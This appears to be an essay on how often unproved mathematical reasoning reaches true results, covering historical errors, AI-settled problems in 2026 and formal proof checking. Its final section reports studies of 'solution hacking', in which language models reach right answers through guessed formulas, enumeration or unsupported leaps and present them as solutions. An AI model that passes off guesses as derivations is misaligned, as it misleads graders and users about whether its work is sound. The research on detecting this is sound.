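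Dehn's lemma had a similar history. It concerns a loop on the boundary of a three-dimensional space. The lemma states that if the loop is the edge of a disc that passes through itself inside the space, but not near the edge, then the loop is also the edge of a disc that doesn't pass through itself. Max Dehn's 1910 proof removed the self-crossings by cutting the disc along them and joining the pieces differently. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser noticed that this fails for some arrangements of crossings. Dehn had relied on the lemma to prove an algebraic test for whether a knot is really knotted, so that proof failed as well. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957 by lifting the disc into a series of covering spaces, in which its crossings become simpler.

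*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many such cases and finds that wrong proofs of true theorems seem much more common than false theorems. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. But false claims get published too. D. J. Bernstein's list of errors includes more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom Math refuted with counterexamples in October 2026.

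These are anecdotes, and they may make false theorems look rarer than they are. In *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, a mailing-list exchange, one participant suggests that people forget false proofs of false claims. Still, it makes sense that faulty proofs often end in true theorems, because mathematicians mostly try to prove claims they already have good reasons to believe. In the Bayes formula, b is high, so the truth of a theorem is weak evidence that its published proof is sound.

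### The Italian school

The same mailing-list exchange gives the Italian school of algebraic geometry as the best-known example of a group that began with careful work, gradually picked up bad habits and ended up publishing falsehoods. From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others worked out a classification of algebraic surfaces that geometers still use. They relied heavily on geometric intuition and often made Steiner's mistake of arguing from how a typical curve or surface behaves without ruling out exceptions.

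At first this mostly led to true theorems with incomplete proofs. In 1904 Enriques published an algebraic proof of an important theorem about how curves on a surface can move in families. Poincaré proved the theorem by other means in 1910. In 1921 Severi pointed out a serious gap in Enriques's proof, and a valid algebraic proof did not appear until the 1960s.

Some of Severi's later claims were false. In the 1930s he claimed, in effect, that a finite number of parameters is enough to classify sets of points on a surface under a standard notion of equivalence. David Mumford proved in 1968 that this is wrong for a large class of surfaces. In 1946 Severi also claimed to prove that a surface of degree six in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Euler's sum could be checked against a decimal value, but refuting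 this bound required finding a surface with more nodes. Wolf Barth published the equation of one with 65 in 1996, and David Jaffe and Daniel Ruberman proved soon afterwards that 65 is the maximum.

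## What the mathematical record says about judging methods by results

Euler's sum and the curve counts on the quintic are famous because unproved reasoning gave the right answer, while Mertens's conjecture and Severi's theorems are famous largely because they were wrong. Such cases don't show how often unproved beliefs in mathematics are right, since people retell both kinds because they are striking.

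Stories about unproved mathematical beliefs can show how a method fails but not how often, because the mix of successes and failures that readers see also depends on how often books retell each kind. Suppose mathematicians hold 1,000 unproved beliefs, of which 950 are true. If books retell one in 50 of the true beliefs and two in five of the false ones, readers will meet 19 successes and 20 failures. If only 600 of the beliefs were true, and books retold one in 30 of those and one in 20 of the false ones, readers would meet 20 of each.

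### Which conjectures people state and settle

Mathematicians usually publish a guess as a conjecture only after it has passed some tests. A mathematician who makes ten guesses may check small cases, discard the eight that fail and publish the other two. If both are true, the published conjectures have a perfect record although eight of the ten guesses were wrong. The accuracy of published conjectures therefore overstates how reliable the guessing is.

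We also know whether a conjecture is true only if someone has settled it. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracks conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimates that about half of notable ones are still open after 100 years, though it warns that various biases probably distort the figure. The settled conjectures may be unusual, because a false conjecture with a small counterexample is quickly disproved, while one that first fails near 10^316 can go undetected by any search.

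It also matters which answer people look for. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* tells how Erik Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove a conjecture about knots. One day he tried to disprove it instead, and succeeded within hours.

### The problems settled in 2026

AI systems helped settle so many open problems in 2026 that we now have a sample of results selected less for being interesting. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so there is no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

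The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. By OpenAI's account, 63 percent of the 372 problems were fully solved and 27 percent were solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues put the number of counterexamples at 78, or 21 percent. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics.

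They also reported that 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, looked at what the Lean code covered. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a count of papers with Lean code overstates how many main theorems a computer has checked. The three papers withdrawn because of a sign error had no Lean code.

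This sample has its own selection effects, since the model solved only about 9 percent of the problems it tried. Counterexamples make up 21 percent of the solved problems. If the model was twice as likely to succeed when the answer was a counterexample, their share among all 4,000 problems would be only 12 percent. If it was half as likely, the share would be 35 percent. The choice of the 4,000 could also skew the sample, and in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI had not explained how it selected them. He also expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months, so the 17 withdrawals and repairs in the first four days are not a reliable error rate.

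### Why a counterexample need not be a surprise

Nobody had a firm view on many open problems, and experts doubt some conjectures long before anyone refutes them, as they did Pólya's. The 21 percent is therefore not the share of expectations that were wrong. One of OpenAI's results refuted the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, a 1957 claim about two ways of defining the dimension of a group. Xiaolei Wu, who works on groups, called this "not so surprising, perhaps" in the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected.

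Sometimes a counterexample refutes only the wording of a claim. Xena gives a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for his online list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A counterexample to a less sensible version would do little to refute what Erdős believed.

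A count of counterexamples can also err in the other direction, because a proof can refute a belief without producing one. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens's conjecture this way. To measure how often mathematicians were right, we would need to know what they expected before each problem was settled, which the count doesn't include.

### Two beliefs that were wrong

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was a real expectation, and it was false. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, placed at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side, give five such pairs. For large n, Erdős used a square grid. Take the distance √1105 between grid points. Since

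1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

and each sum gives eight directions once we allow for signs and order, a point far from the edge of the grid has 32 neighbors at this distance. Shrinking the grid so that √1105 becomes 1 gives about 16n unit distances. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind do better still, so the count grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly faster.

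In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for every ε above 0, any n points in the plane have fewer than n^(1 + ε) unit distances once n is large enough. The best proved upper limit was much weaker, a constant times n^(4/3), so people believed the conjecture largely because nobody had found an arrangement that broke it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. For some fixed ε above 0, it gives arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + ε) unit distances. The Decoder also reports that human researchers adapted its main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

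Eighty years without a better arrangement was weaker evidence that none existed than it seemed. Failed searches are independent only if people search in different places, and specialists did not usually try the algebraic number theory that worked.

The other belief came from a pattern with five known cases. Certain shapes, called framed manifolds with Kervaire invariant 1, can exist only in dimensions of the form 2^n − 2. By the 1980s topologists had found examples in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many expected the pattern to continue and built further conjectures on that assumption. Some called the possibility that it would not the "Doomsday Hypothesis". In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that no examples exist in dimension 254 or above. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* recounts that Victor Snaith had published a book on the subject just weeks earlier,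 warning in the preface that it might be about "things which do not exist".

### What formal checking found

Formalizing an accepted proof is a less selective way to look for errors, because a proof checker stops at every missing step, including those nobody suspected. The largest test so far is Axiom Math's work on the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

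In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34 deviations from the published work, about one for every 440 pages, were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes it as a wrong proof of a true theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way.

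The classification was right, although a claim printed without a necessary hypothesis is false. A long proof can evidently contain false statements and still reach a true conclusion, if someone can correct those statements or replace the parts of the proof that depend on them.

The Lean statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena argues that Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the best evidence that it is right. This makes sense because a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

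Flawed proofs can also reach false conclusions. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal and later championed formal proof, had errors in two published papers. Nautilus reports that he repaired one by proving the same theorems a different way. In the other, the main theorem was false, which took a quarter of a century to confirm. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, on differential equations with prescribed behavior around their singular points. He still believed it when he died in 1967, and Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989.

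Errors can also spread. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led to further errors by at least one later author who relied on it.

### Why conclusions survive bad proofs

Even if most wrong proofs have true conclusions, a wrong proof isn't necessarily good evidence for its conclusion. Suppose mathematicians publish proofs of 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and half of the proofs are wrong, as Boas reportedly suggested. A correct proof can't have a false conclusion, so the 500 wrong proofs include all 50 proofs of false claims. The other 450 have true conclusions, which is 90 percent of the wrong proofs. But 95 percent of all the claims are true, so learning that a proof is wrong should make us slightly less confident in its claim.

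In this example, the high success rate comes entirely from the choice of claims. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds it surprising that mathematicians choose so well, since flawed methods in psychology usually produce wrong results. It suggests they may have good intuitions in the areas they choose to study, or may do much of the reasoning unconsciously. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who suspects that such a sense for truth works only within a person's own field. If so, we can learn little from the record of expert mathematicians about how often flawed arguments by students or computer programs will reach the truth.

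Repairs also make conclusions look more durable than they are. If an author left out a necessary hypothesis, the printed theorem was false. Once someone adds the hypothesis, people tend to say that the theorem survived. This is fair when the change is small, but it hides the fact that some printed claims were false.

Detection works the other way, because one counterexample is enough to expose a false theorem. A true theorem has no counterexamples, so many wrong proofs of true theorems may remain unnoticed. Both effects are hard to measure, so the safest conclusion is that a published theorem is more likely to be true than its proof is to be correct.

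### The debate between Jaffe, Quinn and Thurston

If unproved work is often right, mathematicians need to decide how to treat it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, took up the question while string theorists were producing results like the quintic count. Physics divides its labor between theorists, who can speculate, and experimenters, who check their speculations. Theorists don't have to prove their claims because "contact with reality can be left to experiment". Mathematicians have to check claims by proof instead.

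Jaffe and Quinn would allow speculation, which they called theoretical mathematics, but they wanted authors to label it, such as by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted much of the credit to go to whoever later supplied the proof. Otherwise, someone who announces a result without a full proof takes the credit and leaves others little reason to finish the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career. He put what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. He says that by claiming it he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

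William Thurston was one of Jaffe and Quinn's examples. His geometrization conjecture says that every closed three-dimensional space can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. Thurston had announced a proof for a large class of spaces, but they complained that he had published only "beautiful but insufficient hints".

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston objected that Jaffe and Quinn placed all work on a single scale from speculation to rigor. He argued that the real aim is to help people understand mathematics. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. He thought they had received his results without the way of thinking that produced them. When he worked on geometrization, he put more effort into teaching the ideas and tools. He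 also thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem reflected a desire for understanding more than doubt that the theorem was true.

Many people quote the essay as a general philosophy of mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that they often forget Thurston was defending his own work. In another reply, a contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* argued that theoretical mathematics already existed under the name of applied mathematics, and objected to imposing a burden on one of the few good connections between fields.

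Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* describes their proposal as a matter of truth in advertising. It also discusses Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people believed before anyone had checked the details. The proof turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994.

Grigori Perelman proved the full geometrization conjecture in 2002 and 2003, so Thurston was right about the mathematics. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Jaffe and Quinn's complaint was about what others could check and build on. Their proposal seems right to me in one respect that Thurston's argument doesn't touch:

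 labels make it possible to keep score. If authors present proved and unproved claims in the same way, as the Italian geometers came to do, nobody can later count how often the unproved ones were true.

Understanding matters for reliability too, because people who know why a method works are more likely to notice where it stops working. It also affects what people can do with a result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central.

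### When to trust an unproved method

The easiest way to test a method is to try it on problems with known answers. This would have exposed the error in Steiner's method, which fails for conics tangent to five lines. But the test is better at rejecting bad methods than at confirming good ones. Ramanujan's function for counting primes matched the known counts closely, and the Kervaire pattern held in five separate dimensions. For success on known cases to be good evidence for a method, those cases have to differ from one another in the ways that the new case might differ from them.

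Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence, as long as the methods would not fail for the same reason. Counting primes with a new program doesn't give independent support for the claim that li(x) is always too high, because every program covers the same limited range. Disagreement is also useful, because someone with only one argument might never look for its flaw. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Vaughan Jones, who describes having two seemingly watertight arguments for opposite conclusions, sometimes for months. He looked for the flaw with thought experiments and sometimes computer calculations, and he occasionally had to reverse his conclusion.

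A reason to expect a result is most useful when it gives precise predictions. Hardy and Littlewood's second conjecture was plausible because primes become rarer as numbers grow, but that reason gives no number to test. Their first conjecture predicts the count of twin primes below 10^8 to within about one part in 8,000. Even a precise argument can leave out a relation between the numbers, as the heuristic estimate of how many solutions a³ + b³ = c³ has does.

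Knowing when a method fails is best of all, because we can then check whether it fails in the case at hand. Steiner didn't check that his equations met the condition for Bézout's theorem. But the conditions a method requires often become clear only much later, as they did for Euler's product and Cramér's model.

Here is how the first three criteria apply to some of the best-known cases.

| Claim | Known answers | Independent method | Reason to expect it | Result |
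| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euler's π²/6 | Matched Leibniz's series | Decimal value agreed | A rule for polynomials | Right |
| Steiner's 7,776 conics | Fails for five lines | None | Bézout's theorem, misapplied | Wrong |
| 317,206,375 curves on the quintic | Matched degrees one and two | Disagreed at first, then agreed | Mirror symmetry | Right |
| li(x) is always above π(x) | Held in every count | None | Squares of primes, for typical x | Wrong |
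| Mertens's conjecture | Held in every count | None | None, and coin tosses suggest the opposite | Wrong |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | No better arrangement found | None | Little beyond failed searches | Wrong |

The only correct claims were the two that an independent method eventually supported. But for about a year, a programming error made this criterion count against the correct number of curves. The six cases are also famous ones chosen with hindsight, so they may be a misleading sample.

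In a fairer test, mathematicians would write down how likely they think each conjecture is to be true, and why, before anyone settles it. With a few hundred such predictions, we could check whether about 90 percent of the conjectures they gave a 90 percent chance turned out to be true, and which kinds of reasons led to the most accurate predictions. Wu's remark about the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture can't be used in such a test because it came after the answer was known.

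## How AI models reach right answers without a valid derivation

Most arguments by past mathematicians reach us through books that favor striking cases. AI models are easier to sample, because researchers can give a model a fixed set of problems and read every solution it writes. In August 2026 Ren and colleagues, a group at Alibaba, reported on 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They were looking for solution hacking, and they use three tests to recognize it:

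- The shortcut replaces an essential step. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- The shortcut avoids the skill that the problem is meant to test. An unexpected method that uses the skill is fine.
- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer. It shows only that the answer fits some of the given conditions.

The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a metal salt. It used the data to derive an equation with one unknown, tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count this as clean. In another problem, the salt was 81 percent thallium by mass. The model thought of thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81 percent thallium and stopped. The data rule out thallium carbonate, which is 87 percent thallium, and thallium nitrate, which is 77 percent,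 but the solution is a hack because the model never did the calculation for either.

### Five kinds of shortcut

The thallium solution is an example of answer guessing, in which a model proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, and checks only that it fits. Another model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate. Ren and colleagues describe four other kinds of shortcut.

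In a numerical search, the model approaches the answer by repeated calculation, although the problem calls for a derivation. One example is the search for six consecutive primes with a given product. In enumeration, the model tries candidates one by one, sometimes stopping at the first that fits. For example, it might solve a quadratic equation by trying numbers instead of using the quadratic formula.

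In pattern guessing, a model infers a general rule from a few cases. One problem defined a sequence by a rule that refers to the sequence itself, and asked for a direct formula. The model listed the first six terms, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, and noted that the tenth is 16. It guessed that the nth term is nα rounded down, and chose the golden ratio, about 1.618, for α because it fit those seven terms. But so does every α from 1.6 up to 5/3. With α = 1.6, the first twelve terms are the same as with the golden ratio, but the thirteenth is 20 instead of 21.

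In formula guessing, a model starts from a formula it remembers or finds plausible. When asked for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, one model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2. It checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points but gave no argument that longer tours are impossible.

In one physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck, recalled that the answer is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer is right, and the missing derivation is short. Let u be the mass of rope between one end and a given point. In a uniform rope with no natural length, the tension is proportional to the stretch, so its horizontal and vertical parts are k dx/du and k dy/du for some constant k. Gravity pulls only downwards and equally on each unit of mass.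 For the forces to balance, d²x/du² must be zero and d²y/du² must be constant. So x is linear in u and y is quadratic in u, which makes the curve a parabola.

Formula guessing made up 44 percent of the hacks in mathematics and 66 percent in physics, while answer guessing made up 60 percent in chemistry. The rest included unsupported assertions and solutions that dropped one of the problem's conditions and solved an easier problem. These shares are rough, because an early version of the automatic judge matched the experts' classification of the shortcut in fewer than half of the hacks that both had found.

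Similar habits had appeared in earlier models. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a 2025 review funded by the model's developer, xAI, found that Grok 4 was good at long computations but favored "low-level grinds" and relied on background knowledge. Neither habit is a fault by itself, since a long computation can be valid.

### Who decides what is a hack

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one expert per solution. The experts found hacks in 35.2 percent of the solutions. The rate was 45.9 percent in mathematics, 33.0 percent in chemistry and 26.5 percent in physics.

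Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an early automatic judge had flagged, so these figures don't estimate how often the models hack. To correct for this, they measured separately how often the experts found hacks among flagged and unflagged solutions. For the three models, this gave estimates of about 37 percent in mathematics, 38 percent in chemistry and 22 percent in physics, all higher than the share the early judge had flagged.

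The same three models judged the full set of 3,528 solutions as a panel. A solution counted as hacked if a majority flagged it. No model judged its own work, so if one of the three had written the solution, both of the others had to flag it. On the experts' sample, the panel agreed with the experts 75 percent of the time. It found 61 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions.

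Ren and colleagues conclude that all their hacking rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks in this sample than it wrongly flagged. But whether the panel undercounts depends on how common hacks are. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacked, a panel with the same error rates would flag 61 of them and 153 clean solutions, for a total of 214, more than twice the true number. It would overcount whenever fewer than about 30 percent of the solutions were hacked.

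The sample contained unusually many doubtful cases, so the panel probably raises fewer false alarms elsewhere. On easy problems, it flagged only 2.2 percent of all solutions. The experts' correction also suggests that automatic judging undercounts hacks for the three models as a group, but the measured rate for a single model could still be an overestimate, even if it is low.

### Harder problems and weaker models

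The panel found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent for competition problems and 37.4 percent for questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which are not hacks because a hack by definition reaches the correct answer.

They also overstate the effect of difficulty, because the two harder groups include solutions from weak models that were not part of the easy test. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates are 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 percent, which is a smaller but still large rise.

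To judge outcome grading, the most useful figure is the share of right answers that came from shortcuts. Ren and colleagues give these results for the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems together:

| Model | Right answers | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among right answers | Right without a shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
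| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
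| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranges from 8.2 to 44.1 percent across models. The highest share is for GPT-4.1, an older model that Ren and colleagues included as a weak reference, and no other model exceeds 28.8 percent. GPT-5.5 has the most right answers but falls to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when answers from shortcuts are excluded.

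The two columns of shortcut rates show how much a grader can learn from a right answer. Gemini used shortcuts in 14.1 percent of all its solutions but only 8.2 percent of those with right answers, so a right answer is some evidence against a shortcut. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates are 20.9 and 21.2 percent. Its shortcuts led to the right answer about as often as its other solutions did, so a right answer is almost no evidence either way. This is the case in the Bayes formula where a and b are nearly equal, if we treat solutions without shortcuts as sound, though they can still contain ordinary mistakes.

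Weaker models took more shortcuts but gained less from them. GPT-4.1's shortcuts produced a right answer only 7 percent of the time. In physics, the three models on the panel also gained little from shortcuts because the formulas they asserted were usually wrong.

The way Ren and colleagues matched answers may affect these figures too. They accepted numerical answers within 5 percent of the reference, so a rough estimate could count as correct even when the problem had an exact answer.

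They also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5 to 39.1 to 37.0 percent across GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and from 20.7 to 14.9 to 13.4 percent across Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3 to 43.2 to 20.4 percent across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2 percent with Opus 4.8. A different model judged each family, so only comparisons within a family are reliable. The study includes none of the newer models that MathArena tested in September 2026, such as Opus 5.5. The increase with Opus 4.8 is a reason not to assume that these newer models take fewer shortcuts.

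The form of the answer also seems to matter. PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, had a shortcut rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to search for than formulas, but they didn't test this separately from the other differences between benchmarks.

### When a search proves the answer

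The search for the six primes shouldn't count as solution hacking under Ren and colleagues' own definition, because it meets the first two tests but fails the third. They say it meets the third because the model confirmed only that its candidates had the right product, but for primes a matching product proves the answer.

The headline figures may therefore combine answers without adequate support and well-supported answers that came from an unintended method. Ren and colleagues don't say how many hacks are well supported, but their breakdown by strategy allows a rough estimate. Numerical search and enumeration account for 16 percent of the hacks in mathematics and about 11 percent across the three subjects. Even if all these searches proved their answers, removing them would lower the overall rates by only about a ninth.

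That limit isn't firm, because some guessed answers may also have had conclusive checks. A conclusive check guarantees a right answer, so such cases are probably more common among right answers than among all solutions. But many searches stop at the first candidate that fits, which proves nothing. Most of the hacks are guessed formulas and answers, so the main finding probably holds, though some solutions labeled "hacked" may still be justified.

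### Letting models give up

If a wrong guess isn't penalized, a model has little incentive to report that it can't derive an answer. Ren and colleagues therefore tried instructions that forbade shortcuts and let the model write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of answering. They tested four versions on 1,008 solutions by the panel's three models.

The strictest version required the model to name its method before starting and then label each key step as derived or guessed. Another version, called the guardrail, told the model that only a derivation would earn credit but allowed an exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

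| Instruction | Right answers | Shortcuts among all solutions | Right without a shortcut | Gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, banning shortcuts would have increased how often they reached right answers without shortcuts. That rate stayed about the same or fell, and the models gave up more often. On competition math problems, however, the rate rose from 51.9 to 56.2 percent when the models were told to prove that the answer was the only possible one, so some of their shortcuts there apparently replaced work they could do.

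The strictest instruction also reduced right answers by 8.2 percentage points, and 3.4 of those points came from solutions without shortcuts. So about 40 percent of the lost right answers were ones a grader would have wanted to keep. The guardrail nearly halved the shortcut rate without this loss. It would still look slightly harmful under outcome grading, because the score fell from 41.5 to 39.8 percent.

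The instructions and the judges in this experiment relied on the same expert labels, so a model told to show a derivation might have written one that looked acceptable to the judges without changing how it found the answer. The option to give up reduces the pressure to do this but doesn't remove it.

### Checking every step

Reasoning can be unsound even without a shortcut. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, used a stricter standard, counting a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. They built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose training rewarded correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people.

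Of the 204 problems, 146 had a final answer to check, and the models got 117 of these right. The reviewers found sound reasoning in 58 of the 117, or 49.6 percent.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right with sound reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (an NVIDIA dataset) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
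| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Of the 146 solutions, 88 were unsound, and 59 of those still had the right answer. The chance that unsound reasoning gives a right answer, b, was therefore about 67 percent. For IMO problems, none of the 13 right answers came from sound reasoning, and b was 42 percent, far above what blind guessing would normally achieve on problems without answer options.

The reviewers marked solutions as unsound for calculation errors and mistakes in handling inequalities, as well as for guesses and circular arguments. A solution with one bad step in an otherwise good argument counts the same as a guess, so the 67 percent doesn't mean that the models guessed most of these answers.

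*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* reports experiments that gave general-purpose Llama 3 models and math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math models up to 256 attempts per problem. Human reviewers looked for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

Four of its examples show how different false positives can be:

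- A Llama model faced a problem about pairs of subsets. It wrote seven steps describing calculations it would do, did none of them, and gave the correct answer of 245. Mang and colleagues would call this leap a "miracle step".
- Another problem needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. A Qwen model calculated 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
- A third asked for the last digit of a tower of 24 copies of the number 24, each an exponent of the one below. The model used a tower of only four. Any positive even power of 24 ends in 6, so the height of the tower made no difference.
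- The last asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model found a polynomial that gives 17 and declared this the maximum without proving it.

The model was very close to a proof in the last example. It had already written down that f(0), f(½) and f(1) all lie between −1 and 1. The coefficients are

a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½)

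b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1)

c = f(0)

so |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, which makes 17 the maximum. A grader would have good reason to treat this solution differently from the one that produced 245 without any calculation.

Extra attempts did not eliminate false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. When a separate scoring model chose the best solution, the answer score and the human reviewers' score both generally rose with the number of attempts, but a gap between them remained. False positives were even more common under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer.

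Pass@N is very vulnerable to lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 256 independent guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right answer. If a model can narrow the possibilities to 100, that chance rises to 92 percent. Someone with no answer key can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, so a high pass@N score may be of little practical use.

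### Why the rates differ

The most obvious reason the rates differ is that the studies count different faults. Guo and colleagues count a calculation error as unsound reasoning, but Ren and colleagues treat it as an honest mistake. Guo and colleagues accept a complete search if every step is valid, but Ren and colleagues can count the same search as a hack. The reviewers in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* could forgive small errors that Guo and colleagues do not.

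Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on solutions with correct answers. It reported errors in 53 percent of the 117 solutions without shortcuts and 85 percent of the 109 with them. If 20 percent of a model's right answers came from shortcuts and the checker reported errors at the same rates, it would report them in about 59 percent of the right answers, almost three times the shortcut rate. This is only an illustration, because some of the reported errors may not have been real, but it shows that counting any error instead of only shortcuts can by itself produce a gap as large as the one between these studies.

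The shortcut rate also rises with difficulty, from textbook problems to Humanity's Last Exam, and the largest Qwen model had a higher rate of false positives on harder benchmarks. Guo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. IMO problems had the fewest right answers, and the smallest share of those right answers came with sound solutions. IMO problems usually ask for a proof as well as an answer, and a few small cases may suggest the answer long before anyone can prove it.

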